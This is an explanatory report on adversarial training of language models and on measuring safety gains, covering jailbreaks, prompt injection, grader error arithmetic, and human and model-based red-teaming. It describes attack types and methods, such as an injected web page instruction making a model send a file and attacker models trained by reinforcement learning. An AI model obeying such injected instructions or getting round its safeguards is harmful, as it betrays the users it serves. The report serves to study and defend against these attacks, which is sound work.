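# Adversarial training for language model safety, and how to measure the improvement over an earlier model

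## What adversarial training is and what its headline figures claim

A company that releases a new language model often reports that it is some percentage less likely than the last one to produce content the company's rules forbid. Adversarial training is one method behind such improvements. The developer gathers inputs that make a model break the rules, trains the model to respond acceptably to them, and then tests whether the new model breaks the rules less often than the old one.

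In a well-known example, OpenAI said on its *GPT-4* page that its 2023 model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update cut responses falling short of the company's desired behaviour by 65–80% in conversations about mental and emotional distress. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which announced a model that attacks other models, reports "6x fewer failures" than the company's best model of four months earlier, on its hardest test of one type of attack. None of these statements gives the number of failures for either model, so a reader cannot tell whether the 82% reduction started from failures on half of the test prompts or on one in a thousand.

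Some figures are even harder to interpret. In 2026 OpenAI wrote that safe-response performance on GPT-5.5 Instant "improved by 52%" in cases of possible harm to others, which could mean a relative increase or a rise of 52 percentage points. If the earlier rate was 40%, the new one could be 61% or 92%. The company was clearer about GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. On a set of tests in which users try to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%, so the share of requests without a refusal fell from 41% to 8.5%. Both rates still depend on who wrote the requests and what counted as a refusal.

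### How a model learns to refuse

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of text, most of it from the internet. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the word that came next more probable. After pretraining, the model can continue almost any text, including one on how to commit a crime, because the procedure has rewarded only accurate prediction.

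The second stage, fine-tuning, shapes how the model responds to people. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document published with that model, describes a typical recipe. People write examples of good responses to given inputs, called demonstrations, and the model learns to imitate them. People then rank several of the model's outputs for the same input from best to worst, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. Finally, the developer applies reinforcement learning, in which the reward model scores the main model's responses and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the rankers prefer a refusal for some class of request, the model learns to refuse requests of that class.

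A refusal is a response that declines the request. The developer's safety policy, its written rules on what the model may produce, determines which requests the model should refuse. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 covered categories of its content policy such as hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice. To teach the model more precisely which requests to refuse, OpenAI also used a copy of GPT-4 to grade responses against a rubric written by people, with separate options for a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content and a safe answer. The company rewarded the model for refusing prompts known to be harmful and for answering prompts known to be safe.

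Refusal is no longer the only aim of safety training. In August 2025, OpenAI announced in *From hard refusals to safe-completions* that it had trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful response it could within safety limits. Its example is a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which might come from someone preparing for the Fourth of July or from someone building explosives. In such a case, a partial answer may be more appropriate than a flat refusal. A refusal rate like Astra's 91.5% therefore measures only part of what the developer now means by safe behaviour.

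Adversarial training belongs to the second stage and can use either of the two techniques. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) points out that with demonstrations, someone must supply the proper response to every hostile input. Reinforcement learning needs only the hostile input and a way to score what the model does, which makes it easier to train on attacks in bulk.

### Terms for attacks and for results

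An adversarial prompt is an input that a person or program writes to make a model break its developer's rules. Most work in this field concerns two types. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get content that the developer has trained the model to withhold, for instance by rewording the request or presenting it as fiction. In a prompt injection, the attacker places an instruction where the model will read it and tries to override instructions that should have priority. Wallace and colleagues call an injection direct when it is in the user's message and conflicts with rules set by the developer or the company running the application. They call it indirect when it is in third-party material, such as a web page or document that the model opens during a task.

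The victim of an indirect injection is usually the user, who has asked for something innocent. The action that follows may also be innocent in itself. For example, sending a file to an address is fine if the user wants it, but a serious breach if the instruction came from a stranger's web page. A model can therefore resist jailbreaks well and injections badly, or the reverse, so a figure for one is little evidence about the other. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate headings for the two.

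Red teaming is a deliberate search for a model's failures by people or by other models. For GPT-4, OpenAI adopted a definition that includes the phrase "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", and it recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields from chemistry to law, to probe the model. A good red team looks where it expects failures, so the prompts it finds are useful for training but a poor guide to how often the model fails in general.

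To measure the improvement, a developer needs a test and a baseline. The baseline is the earlier model, in a stated version and configuration. There can be more than one. OpenAI, for example, compared GPT-4.5's test results with those of both GPT-4o and o1. The failure rate is the share of test prompts on which a model's response breaks the stated policy.

A related measure, the attack success rate, causes more confusion. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as the fraction of attacks that a person or program judged successful. This definition doesn't specify what counts as one attack. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues count the test cases in which at least one attempt succeeds, while a chart in OpenAI's announcement of the same work averages over all attempts. If an attack works on one try in ten, averaging over all attempts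 gives a success rate of 10%, but counting whether at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds gives about 65%. The rate has no definite meaning without the number of attempts, so this report uses the term to mean the share of attack goals that the attacker achieved within a stated number of attempts.

### From altered images to hostile text

The method is older than today's language models. In the early 2010s, researchers discovered that they could make an image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into categories, give a wrong answer by altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how such small changes add up, using a very simple classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results. If every pixel shifts by a tiny amount, upwards where its weight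 is positive and downwards where it is negative, the sum rises by that amount times the average size of a weight times the number of pixels. In an image with many thousands of pixels, that can be enough to change the category.

In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. It measures how much the network's error would rise with a small change in each pixel, and computing it takes little computation. Earlier researchers had tried training on altered images, but they needed a slow search to produce each one. Goodfellow and colleagues could produce them during training. They counted the original image and its altered version equally, and they kept making new alterations aimed at the current network because a network soon learns to handle the old ones.

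Three years later, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) defined exactly what they wanted a network to resist. For every image they fixed a set of permitted changes, such as all those that alter no pixel by more than a given amount, and trained the network on the worst change in the set. If the worst permitted change does not fool the network, no permitted change does, including ones that nobody has thought of. This guarantee depends on how well the search finds the worst case, and Mądry and colleagues accepted that theirs could miss an isolated one.

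Little of this carries over to text, because a word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. The gradient may indicate a direction that would raise the error, but there may be no word in that direction. An automated attacker therefore has to search through combinations of words, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) notes that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described this type of search as close to random guessing and said that the best attacks often came from human experts. Language models trained as attackers, including GPT-Red, have since made that judgement out of date.

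There is also no sensible way to limit which changes an attacker may make to a prompt. With images, the limit ensures that the correct label stays the same. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, "dog" is the correct answer. Rando and colleagues observe that this reason for a limit does not apply to jailbreaks, because the forbidden content is forbidden whatever the prompt was. Any prompt could therefore be an attack, including a role-play, a very long input or a string of gibberish. Measures of distance between texts do not help much, because a small edit such as adding "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning. Some inputs also technically succeed but are worthless as attacks, such as a request to repeat a harmful passage the user has just typed.

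It is also harder to tell whether an attack has worked on a language model than on an image classifier. An image has a correct label, so the classifier's answer can be checked against it. But people may disagree about whether a language model's response is harmful, as Schwinn and colleagues point out, and some responses fall in between because the model agrees to help but gives wrong instructions. Early studies checked for stock refusal phrases, while later ones mostly use another language model to judge the responses, which also makes mistakes.

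A developer who trains a language model on hostile prompts therefore has a weaker basis for claiming robustness than Mądry and colleagues had. The training covers the prompts that someone has found and any others the model generalises to, but there is no argument that the result extends to all the rest. Wallace and colleagues warn that a model can fit the particular attack patterns in a limited collection and remain vulnerable to an attacker who changes approach. Without a guarantee, developers have to rely on test results, which they report as percentages, and the value of those percentages depends heavily on the test used.

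### Whether the training helped, and by how much

A developer who reports a headline percentage is usually claiming both that the training helped and that it helped by the stated amount. The developer can have good evidence that the training helped but almost none for the size of the improvement.

Chouldechova and colleagues use an imaginary drug trial to distinguish description, inference and evaluation. In the trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% of those on the standard one. Comparing these percentages describes only the patients in the trial. Saying that the treatment would do better among patients in general is an inference, which requires enough patients from the right population. Calling the treatment superior is an evaluation, which also depends on side effects and cost. For language models, the test prompts correspond to the patients, and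 the population is the range of attacks the developer cares about. Refusing harmless requests would be one side effect.

In this example, chance decides which patient gets which treatment, so the treatment is the only systematic difference between the groups. Model releases rarely have this feature, because successive models differ in many ways at once. OpenAI attributed GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 to a combination of measures that included filtering the pretraining text, human feedback, the rubric-based rewards and training on attempts by hired labellers to get round the rules. Only the last of these is adversarial training in the sense used here, and GPT-4 was a more capable model to begin with. The comparison may be sound as a comparison of two products, but it cannot show what the adversarial training contributed.

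To show that, a developer would train the same model with and without the adversarial prompts, keep everything else equal, and test both versions on prompts neither had seen in training. The direction of the difference would then be enough, provided the difference was too large to be due to chance and the safer version was not safer only because it had become less useful. OpenAI acknowledges the risk of lost usefulness in its GPT-Red announcement: "A model that does less is naturally harder to attack".

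The size of the reported improvement depends heavily on which attacks the test set contains. Suppose that training stops every role-play jailbreak and changes nothing else. If role-play accounts for 80% of the baseline model's failures on the test set, the developer will report 80% fewer failures. If it accounts for 30%, the same training on the same model will yield a 30% reduction. Both figures are correct, but neither measures how much safer the model is against the attacks it will meet unless the test set resembles those attacks.

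Errors in judging the responses distort the headline figure in a similar way. Suppose the true failure rate falls from 10% to 2%, a reduction of 80%, and the judge wrongly marks 2% of acceptable responses as failures in both models. The measured rates are then 11.8% and about 4%, a reduction of only 66%. The judge makes this error at the same rate for both models, and the result still correctly shows an improvement, but the headline figure is 14 points too low. Testing the two models with different procedures is worse, because it can make the less safe model look safer. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another, a mistake no competent medical study would make. Giving the attacker one attempt against the new model and ten against the old one would be the same mistake.

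Some developers claim only that a new model is more robust than an earlier one, without saying by how much. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol and credited new training techniques, but gave no percentage. Supporting that statement requires a controlled comparison, but not a representative sample of the world's jailbreaks. The refusal rates of 91.5% and 59% for the same two models would need such a sample to be read as more than scores on OpenAI's own set of cyber requests.

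## Defining an unsafe output and grading responses

To measure how often a model produces unsafe outputs, a developer first writes a policy that defines them and turns it into a rubric. The developer then chooses a grader to apply the rubric to each response, checks the grader against expert labels separately for each model, and corrects the measured rates for the errors found. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that jailbreak studies rarely report the check against expert labels, but the rates cannot be corrected without it.

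### From policy to rubric

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which OpenAI split its policy in two. A content policy defined which requests were unsafe, and a behaviour policy set out how the model should respond to each kind. The model was supposed to refuse some requests briefly. If a user asked for self-harm methods, it was supposed to refuse and acknowledge the user's emotional state. It was supposed to answer some borderline requests normally, such as a request to classify a text about harmful material.

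This detail matters because people fill gaps in a policy with their own assumptions. In one of the team's experiments, some annotators ranking responses about self-harm preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

A policy must also specify whether a response has to be useful to an attacker to count as a failure. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated graders, human labellers counted a response as harmful if the model complied with a harmful request, even if its malicious code would not run. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if the response answered the original question completely and clearly. The first definition suits a test of whether training has changed the model's tendency to comply, while the second better indicates what an attacker would gain.

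Counting partial answers as unsafe can change the result even more. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tried 250 adversarial prompts on each of seven small open models. Their grader classified 29.1% of the responses as "harmful" or "partial", but only 2.6% as "harmful". They decided to count partial answers after seeing the grader's results. A developer comparing two models should decide whether to count them before seeing any results, to avoid choosing whichever definition makes the new model look better.

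The rubric turns the policy into questions that a grader can answer about a single response. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes using a copy of GPT-4 as the grader during training and calls it a rule-based reward model. The grader received the response, a multiple-choice rubric and, optionally, the user's prompt, but no worked examples.

The rubric's four classes (a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, disallowed content, and a safe answer) also work for measurement. On harmful prompts, the failure rate is the share of responses with disallowed content. On harmless prompts, the over-refusal rate is the share of responses in either refusal class. Because badly worded refusals have their own class, the grader doesn't count an irritating response as unsafe.

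Mu and colleagues later broke the rubric into smaller pieces because they found that language models were more accurate on narrow questions than on a long policy. Their grader estimated the probability that each of several statements about the response was true, such as that it contained an apology, criticised the user or complied with any part of the request. Fixed rules then combined these estimates. If the model should have refused, a refusal without criticism ranked highest, a judgmental refusal ranked lower, and compliance was unacceptable.

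The researchers labelled 518 responses themselves to test the grader. With the same rubric, its average accuracy was 43.8% using the smallest underlying model, which is too low to be useful, and a fairly reliable 93.6% using the largest. They had also used those responses to tune the grader's instructions, so its accuracy on new responses may be lower.

### Choosing a grader

Developers judge other graders against human experts, but experts are slow and expensive, and they sometimes disagree. Most developers therefore have people label a sample and use an automated grader for the rest. The automated grader can be a search for refusal phrases, a language model with a rubric, or a classifier trained only to grade responses, such as the one that comes with HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests.

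*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Yujie Mu, 2026) compared six automated graders on two human-labelled sets of 400 and 330 responses. JADES performed best, agreeing with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. It divides a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. StrongREJECT, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the response is, reached 89.5% and 93.0%. Graders that gave a single overall verdict did worse. Each set came from a team that also designed one of the six graders, which could favour that team's design, but JADES came first on both.

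Accuracy can be misleading when most attacks fail. The set of 330 responses comes from Huang and colleagues, who left out obvious refusals to make it difficult. Human labellers judged 73 of the attacks (22%) successful, so a grader that marked every attack as a failure would be right 78% of the time. One grader in the test did this. The last column below shows the attack success rate each grader's labels would have given, calculated from the published figures.

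| Grader | Accuracy | Successful attacks caught | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases, then Llama Guard | 77.9% | 0% | 0% |
| StrongREJECT | 80.9% | 25.7% | 8% |
| HarmBench classifier | 80.3% | 84.9% | 35% |
| JailbreakRadar | 29.1% | 98.6% | 92% |
| JailMeter | 97.3% | 94.5% | 22% |

Three of these graders have an accuracy of about 80%, but developers using them would report success rates of 0%, 8% and 35% for the same responses. JailMeter's result is excellent, but its designers also built the test. In Yujie Mu's comparison, JailMeter ranked below JADES and StrongREJECT on this set.

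StrongREJECT's accuracy on these responses was 80.9% in one study and 93.0% in the other. Huang and colleagues ran its rubric on GPT-4o mini, while Yujie Mu used a version of Qwen modified not to refuse harmful material. The set-ups also differed in smaller ways, but the gap shows why a developer can't rely on an accuracy figure published for the rubric alone. The developer has to check accuracy using the same rubric, instructions and model that will grade the test.

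### How grader errors distort an improvement

Suppose that a model gives 1,000 responses, of which 100 are unsafe. The share of unsafe responses that the grader catches is its true positive rate, or TPR. The share of safe responses that it wrongly flags is its false positive rate, or FPR. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the grader flags 90 of the 100 unsafe responses and 45 of the 900 safe ones. The developer sees 135 failures, a rate of 13.5%, when the true rate is 10%. In general:

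observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Now suppose that training reduces the true rate to 2%. The grader flags 18 of the 20 unsafe responses and 49 of the 980 safe ones, which gives an observed rate of 6.7%. The true rate fell by 80%, but the observed rate fell by only 50%, from 13.5% to 6.7%. Almost three quarters of the new model's recorded failures are false alarms.

If TPR and FPR are the same for both models, subtracting one model's equation from the other's shows that the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. Here a true fall of 8 percentage points is observed as 8 × 0.85, or 6.8 points. The relative reduction shrinks more because false alarms are counted in both models' observed rates.

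False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its automatic labels would mark about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns as violations of its harassment policy. A grader that wrongly flagged 10 of every 100,000 safe turns would produce a higher rate than that even for a perfectly safe model. OpenAI warns that such labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours.

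A grader can distort the comparison more if its error rates differ between the two models. Suppose both models have a true failure rate of 10% and the grader never flags a safe response. If it catches 90% of the old model's failures but only 60% of the new model's, the observed rates are 9% and 6%. The developer would then report a 33% improvement even though the true failure rate hasn't changed. This could happen if training changes the model's style so that harmful detail appears in the middle of a cautious answer, where the grader overlooks it.

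This can happen even when the grader is equally accurate on both models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the grader is right about 80% of the responses from each. The average observed success rates are still 46% and 60%, because the grader has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, but 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. It misses more successful attacks on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second, but its total error rate is the same on both.

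### Checking the grader on each model

Studies of real graders suggest that such differences are common. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two graders, one based on rules and one on GPT-4, that often labeled safe responses from Anthropic's Claude 2.1, which had a distinctive style, as harmful. The graders rarely made this mistake with other models. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-message jailbreaks, reports especially low agreement between people and a GPT-4.1 mini grader on responses from two of five models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. For those two models, the attack success rates from two newer graders differed by about 30%.

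The worst results for automated graders come from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which uses human labels for 6,642 responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. It tested four graders on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful, and found that on average the graders did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier correctly graded 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of the responses from a larger Gemma model. In Yujie Mu's test, the same classifier agreed with people on 88.3% of the set of 400.

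How the researchers selected responses probably explains much of this gap. They labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, and by their count people judged 5,205 of the 6,642 harmless. The collection therefore consists largely of responses that StrongREJECT misgraded, and it leaves out the many plain refusals that almost any grader gets right. This makes it a poor guide to overall accuracy, but good evidence that a large share of the "successes" in an attack study can be false alarms.

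Grading errors can also vary by subject. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that a combination of three automated graders agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 responses from four models, including Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The combined grader missed 33% of the real jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% of those in cybersecurity. If adversarial training mainly removed a model's cybersecurity failures, biology would make up more of the remaining failures, so the grader would miss a larger share of the new model's failures than of the old model's.

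The labelled sample should therefore contain responses from both models and cover the same attacks and subjects as the full test. The labellers should not know which model wrote a response or what the grader decided. A sample of only flagged responses can show how many were false alarms, but not how many failures the grader missed.

Even a well-designed sample for checking a grader needs careful arithmetic. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked a GPT-4o mini grader on 100 responses it had called unsafe and 100 it had called safe, drawn from three models, three sets of prompts and three versions of the training. People agreed with the grader on 93% of the responses, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements the grader had called an unsafe response safe. The paper concluded that its harmful-response rates were slightly too low.

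The error could be much larger than that. Suppose the grader flags 100 of 1,000 responses and errs at the same rates within each group as in the sample. Of the 100 responses it flags, 99 are unsafe. Of the 900 it passes, 117 (13%) are unsafe. The true failure rate is therefore 21.6%, more than double the observed 10%, and the grader's TPR is only 46%. A developer who samples equally from flagged and passed responses must weight each group by its share of the full test before calculating the error rates.

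### Correcting the measured rates

Once the developer has estimated the grader's error rates, rearranging the earlier equation gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

In the first example, (13.5% − 5%) ÷ 0.85 = 10% and (6.7% − 5%) ÷ 0.85 = 2%, which recovers the 80% reduction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it with a human-labelled sample and reporting a confidence interval, a range that reflects the uncertainty in the estimate.

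That uncertainty can be large. Suppose the real FPR is 5%, but the estimate from the labelled sample is 4% or 6%. The new model's corrected failure rate would then be 3.1% or 0.8% instead of 2%, and the reduction would be 72% or 91%. Estimating an FPR of about 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,800 labelled safe responses, far more than most of these studies have for any one model.

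The correction is also unreliable when TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J, is small, because dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of about 1.2 points in the corrected rate when J is 0.85, and five points when J is 0.2. With a grader as weak as the second, improving the grader is more useful than refining the formula.

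Labelling responses from only one model and applying the resulting error rates to both would save money, but it can leave a false improvement uncorrected. In the example of the false 33% improvement, dividing both observed rates by the old model's TPR of 0.9 gives 10% and 6.7%, which is still a 33% improvement. Dividing each model's observed rate by its own TPR gives 10% for both.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested graders on exam questions rather than safety tests. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. In one comparison, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the more accurate model appear less accurate, with high apparent confidence.

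In Fiedler's simulations, the PPI++ method was more dependable. It starts with the rate people found in the labelled sample and adjusts it according to the difference between the grader's rates on the full test and on that sample. Like the older formula when used safely, it requires labelled responses from each model.

### Whether the order of models changes

A developer may only need to know which model is safer, not the exact failure rates. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) tested whether the models' ranking changes with the grading instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded six models' responses to the same 400 HarmBench requests, using 12 different sets of instructions. Although all 12 sets used the same definition of harm, DeepSeek V3's measured failure rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

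The order of the models was more stable than the rates. Zhang measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.89, so two sets of instructions typically disagreed about the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models. In a second experiment with three grader models, the average fell to 0.74, or about two pairs in 15. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under all 12 sets of instructions, and MiniMax M2 was the safest or tied for safest. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were closer together, changed places. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment cannot show which instructions were best.

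*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 13 models under a range of tests and scoring methods. Models at the top and bottom of the ranking mostly stayed there, while one in the middle, fine-tuned for finance, moved across nine positions. A large improvement between two versions of a model is therefore likely to still appear with a different grader, but a small one may not.

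Changing the instructions affects the size of a measured improvement much more than its direction. If GPT-4.1 were the old model in Zhang's experiment and MiniMax M2 the new one, one set of instructions would show no improvement, with both models failing 4.2% of the time. Another would give GPT-4.1 a failure rate of 5.0% and MiniMax M2 a rate of 0.0%, which a developer could announce as a 100% reduction. No set of instructions makes MiniMax M2 look worse than GPT-4.1.

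### Signs of a bad grader

The quickest way to check a grader is to read the responses it has flagged. Niloy and Rahaman first used a grader that searched for refusal phrases and treated most other responses as successful attacks. It gave Llama-3.1-8B a failure rate of 40.8%, against 16.8% for the earlier Llama-3-8B, which made the newer model look far less safe. But the grader's list contained only straight apostrophes, and Llama-3.1-8B often wrote its refusals with curly ones. At least 49 of its 102 recorded failures were such refusals. The grader also counted as successful attacks many responses in which a model had failed to decode a disguised request.

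Another grader, a language model that assessed the content, gave rates of 18.4% and 17.2% for the two Llama models, which almost eliminated the apparent difference between them. With this grader, Mistral-7B looked worst of the seven models instead of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers had not yet validated this grader either, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm than the grader had reported.

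Garbled or empty output is another common source of false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a grader that flagged responses containing only an end-of-text marker. Attacks that use gibberish strings may be especially likely to produce such output, which can make them seem more effective than they are. Repeated attempts increase the risk, because each extra response is another chance for a false alarm. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that tried many variations had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

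Missed failures are harder to notice because nobody has a reason to read responses that passed. To find them, a developer has to have experts label a random sample of passed responses from each model, particularly after training that changes how the model declines requests. Adding more automated graders is not a substitute. The same study found requests on which its four graders agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

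When a developer replaces a bad grader, the old model's published score becomes hard to compare with the new model's, because it came from the previous grader. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test sets change over time, and that readers should generally not compare new scores with those in earlier documents. The developer should keep the old model's responses, or generate them again, and grade both models' responses under the same policy with the same grader.

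## Finding adversarial prompts and training on them

Once a developer can recognise a failure, it needs prompts that cause one. Experts, crowd workers, ordinary users and other language models can supply them at very different costs, and their prompts differ in variety and in how closely they resemble what a real attacker would write. Developers first collected attacks by hand and later trained models to write them. OpenAI now trains attacker and defender models against each other.

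### Attacks written by people

Outside experts are an expensive source of adversarial prompts, but they can recognise dangerous answers in their field that other people can't. *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how OpenAI decides which risks to test first, recruits people with matching expertise and gives them a particular version of the model. OpenAI can later turn their examples into automated tests for future models. Experts can test a version without safeguards to find out what the model is able to do, or a version with safeguards to find out where those safeguards fail.

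Experts mostly look for the dangers they know about. The people who tested GPT-4 tended to have higher education or industry experience, and ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI acknowledged that its recruitment probably favoured risks that already concerned universities and AI companies.

Crowd workers are cheaper and more numerous. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic hired 324 of them in the United States and collected 38,961 attacks. Most came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic paid $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations, or less than $2 an attack. At those rates, the whole collection would have cost between $58,000 and $74,000.

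After each message, the worker saw two responses and chose the more harmful one. The second response gave the worker another chance to catch a failure, and each choice provided ranking data. Anthropic used the choices from attacks on one model to train a reward model that scored harmful responses lower. In rejection sampling, the chatbot generated 16 responses to each message, and the worker saw only the two that the reward model scored highest. Anthropic also used the scores in reinforcement learning, which trained the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses.

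The workers also attacked the improved models, without knowing which model they had. Rejection sampling produced the most resistant models, though the researchers thought this might be because the responses were evasive. Larger models were harder to attack than smaller ones only when they were trained with reinforcement learning.

The collection was less varied than its size suggests. About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. Because pay depended on the number of conversations, some workers reused a template and changed only a word or two. The researchers found no attacks that asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included code. Anthropic's staff also found role-play attacks that the collection lacked. Some workers asked for instructions for making weapons or drugs, and the researchers did not know whether those workers could tell a correct answer from a wrong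 one.

A developer's own users provide realistic prompts at little extra cost. With users' consent, OpenAI used production traffic (the messages people send to its products) as the main source of prompts for shaping GPT-4's refusals. But violations are rare in ordinary use. At the rate OpenAI estimated for harassment with GPT-5.6, a developer would have to search nearly 12,000 turns to find one. A developer who relies on production traffic also learns of an attack only after somebody has tried it on a public product.

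### Attacks written by models

A language model can write attacks much faster than people can. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind used Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to attack a chatbot based on the same model. They gave Gopher the beginning of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list until they had half a million different questions. The chatbot answered them all, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive.

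These questions revealed different weaknesses from the ones people had found. The classifier rated only 2.3% of them as offensive, compared with 36% of the questions in a collection written by paid human attackers. People often tried to provoke a chatbot with offensive questions, while innocent questions from Gopher could also draw offensive replies. Perez and colleagues concluded that the model's questions and the human ones complemented each other.

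Reinforcement learning, with a reward for each offensive reply, raised the success rate to more than 40%. However, 78% of the resulting questions contained the word "invisible", because training had converged on one type of question that worked. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model preserved more variety but reduced the success rate. With that penalty, the questions were about as difficult and varied as the human-written ones.

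This loss of variety is a serious problem for adversarial training, because a thousand versions of one question probably teach the target model little more than ten would. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI addressed it in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They first had a language model list many different attack goals, each with its own criterion for success. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write attacks to achieve those goals.

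The second model wrote several attacks in a row for each goal. An attack scored well if it succeeded, was short and differed from the model's earlier attempts. The first attempt also had to stay close to a simple example of the goal. The researchers multiplied the scores to calculate the reward, so even a very effective attack received a low reward if it repeated an old one. They compared tactics separately from subject matter by representing each attack as a list of numbers and removing the part associated with its goal.

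The table shows how four types of attacker performed at jailbreaking GPT-4 Turbo. A diversity score near zero means the attacks were almost identical.

| Attacker | Attack success rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, with no attack training | 1% | 0.24 |
| Trained only to succeed | 96% | 0.02 |
| Trained with a criterion for each goal | 89% | 0.11 |
| Also trained to vary its tactics | 79% | 0.14 |

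The success rates look more impressive than they are because they count any response that OpenAI's general moderation classifier flagged, whether or not it gave the attacker what the goal specified. When Beutel and colleagues checked the responses against the specific goals, the third attacker succeeded 15% of the time and attackers that also varied their attacks succeeded only 3% of the time, so training had mostly taught them to trigger the classifier. On indirect prompt injections, where success was measured only by the specific goal, the attacker trained to vary its tactics succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for the prompted model.

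Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker can also earn rewards by exploiting the grader's mistakes. If a developer trains on these false successes, the target model learns to avoid acceptable responses.

Prompted models have become much better attackers since 2024. In a test by Wallace and colleagues, GPT-5.5 did about as well as human red-teamers when it had one attempt at each indirect injection. But removing a model's tendency to refuse does not make it a skilled attacker. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as attackers against GPT-4.1 in conversations of up to five turns. The ordinary version achieved 60% of the HarmBench goals, and a version with its refusals removed achieved 55%. After training as an attacker, the model achieved 91%.

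### How OpenAI trained GPT-4 on attacks

OpenAI combined several of these sources for GPT-4. A moderation classifier, GPT-4 and human reviewers sorted production traffic into content policy categories. OpenAI then added prompts from its red team, language models, and internal and public datasets.

The training followed the usual sequence of demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model sometimes produces, so OpenAI added machine-written demonstrations of refusals in the style it wanted. It then used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. For some prompts, a rubric-based grader provided a second reward alongside the reward model's score. The two rewards sometimes conflicted because some human rankings contradicted the rubric. OpenAI rewrote some of that ranking data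 and adjusted the weight of each reward.

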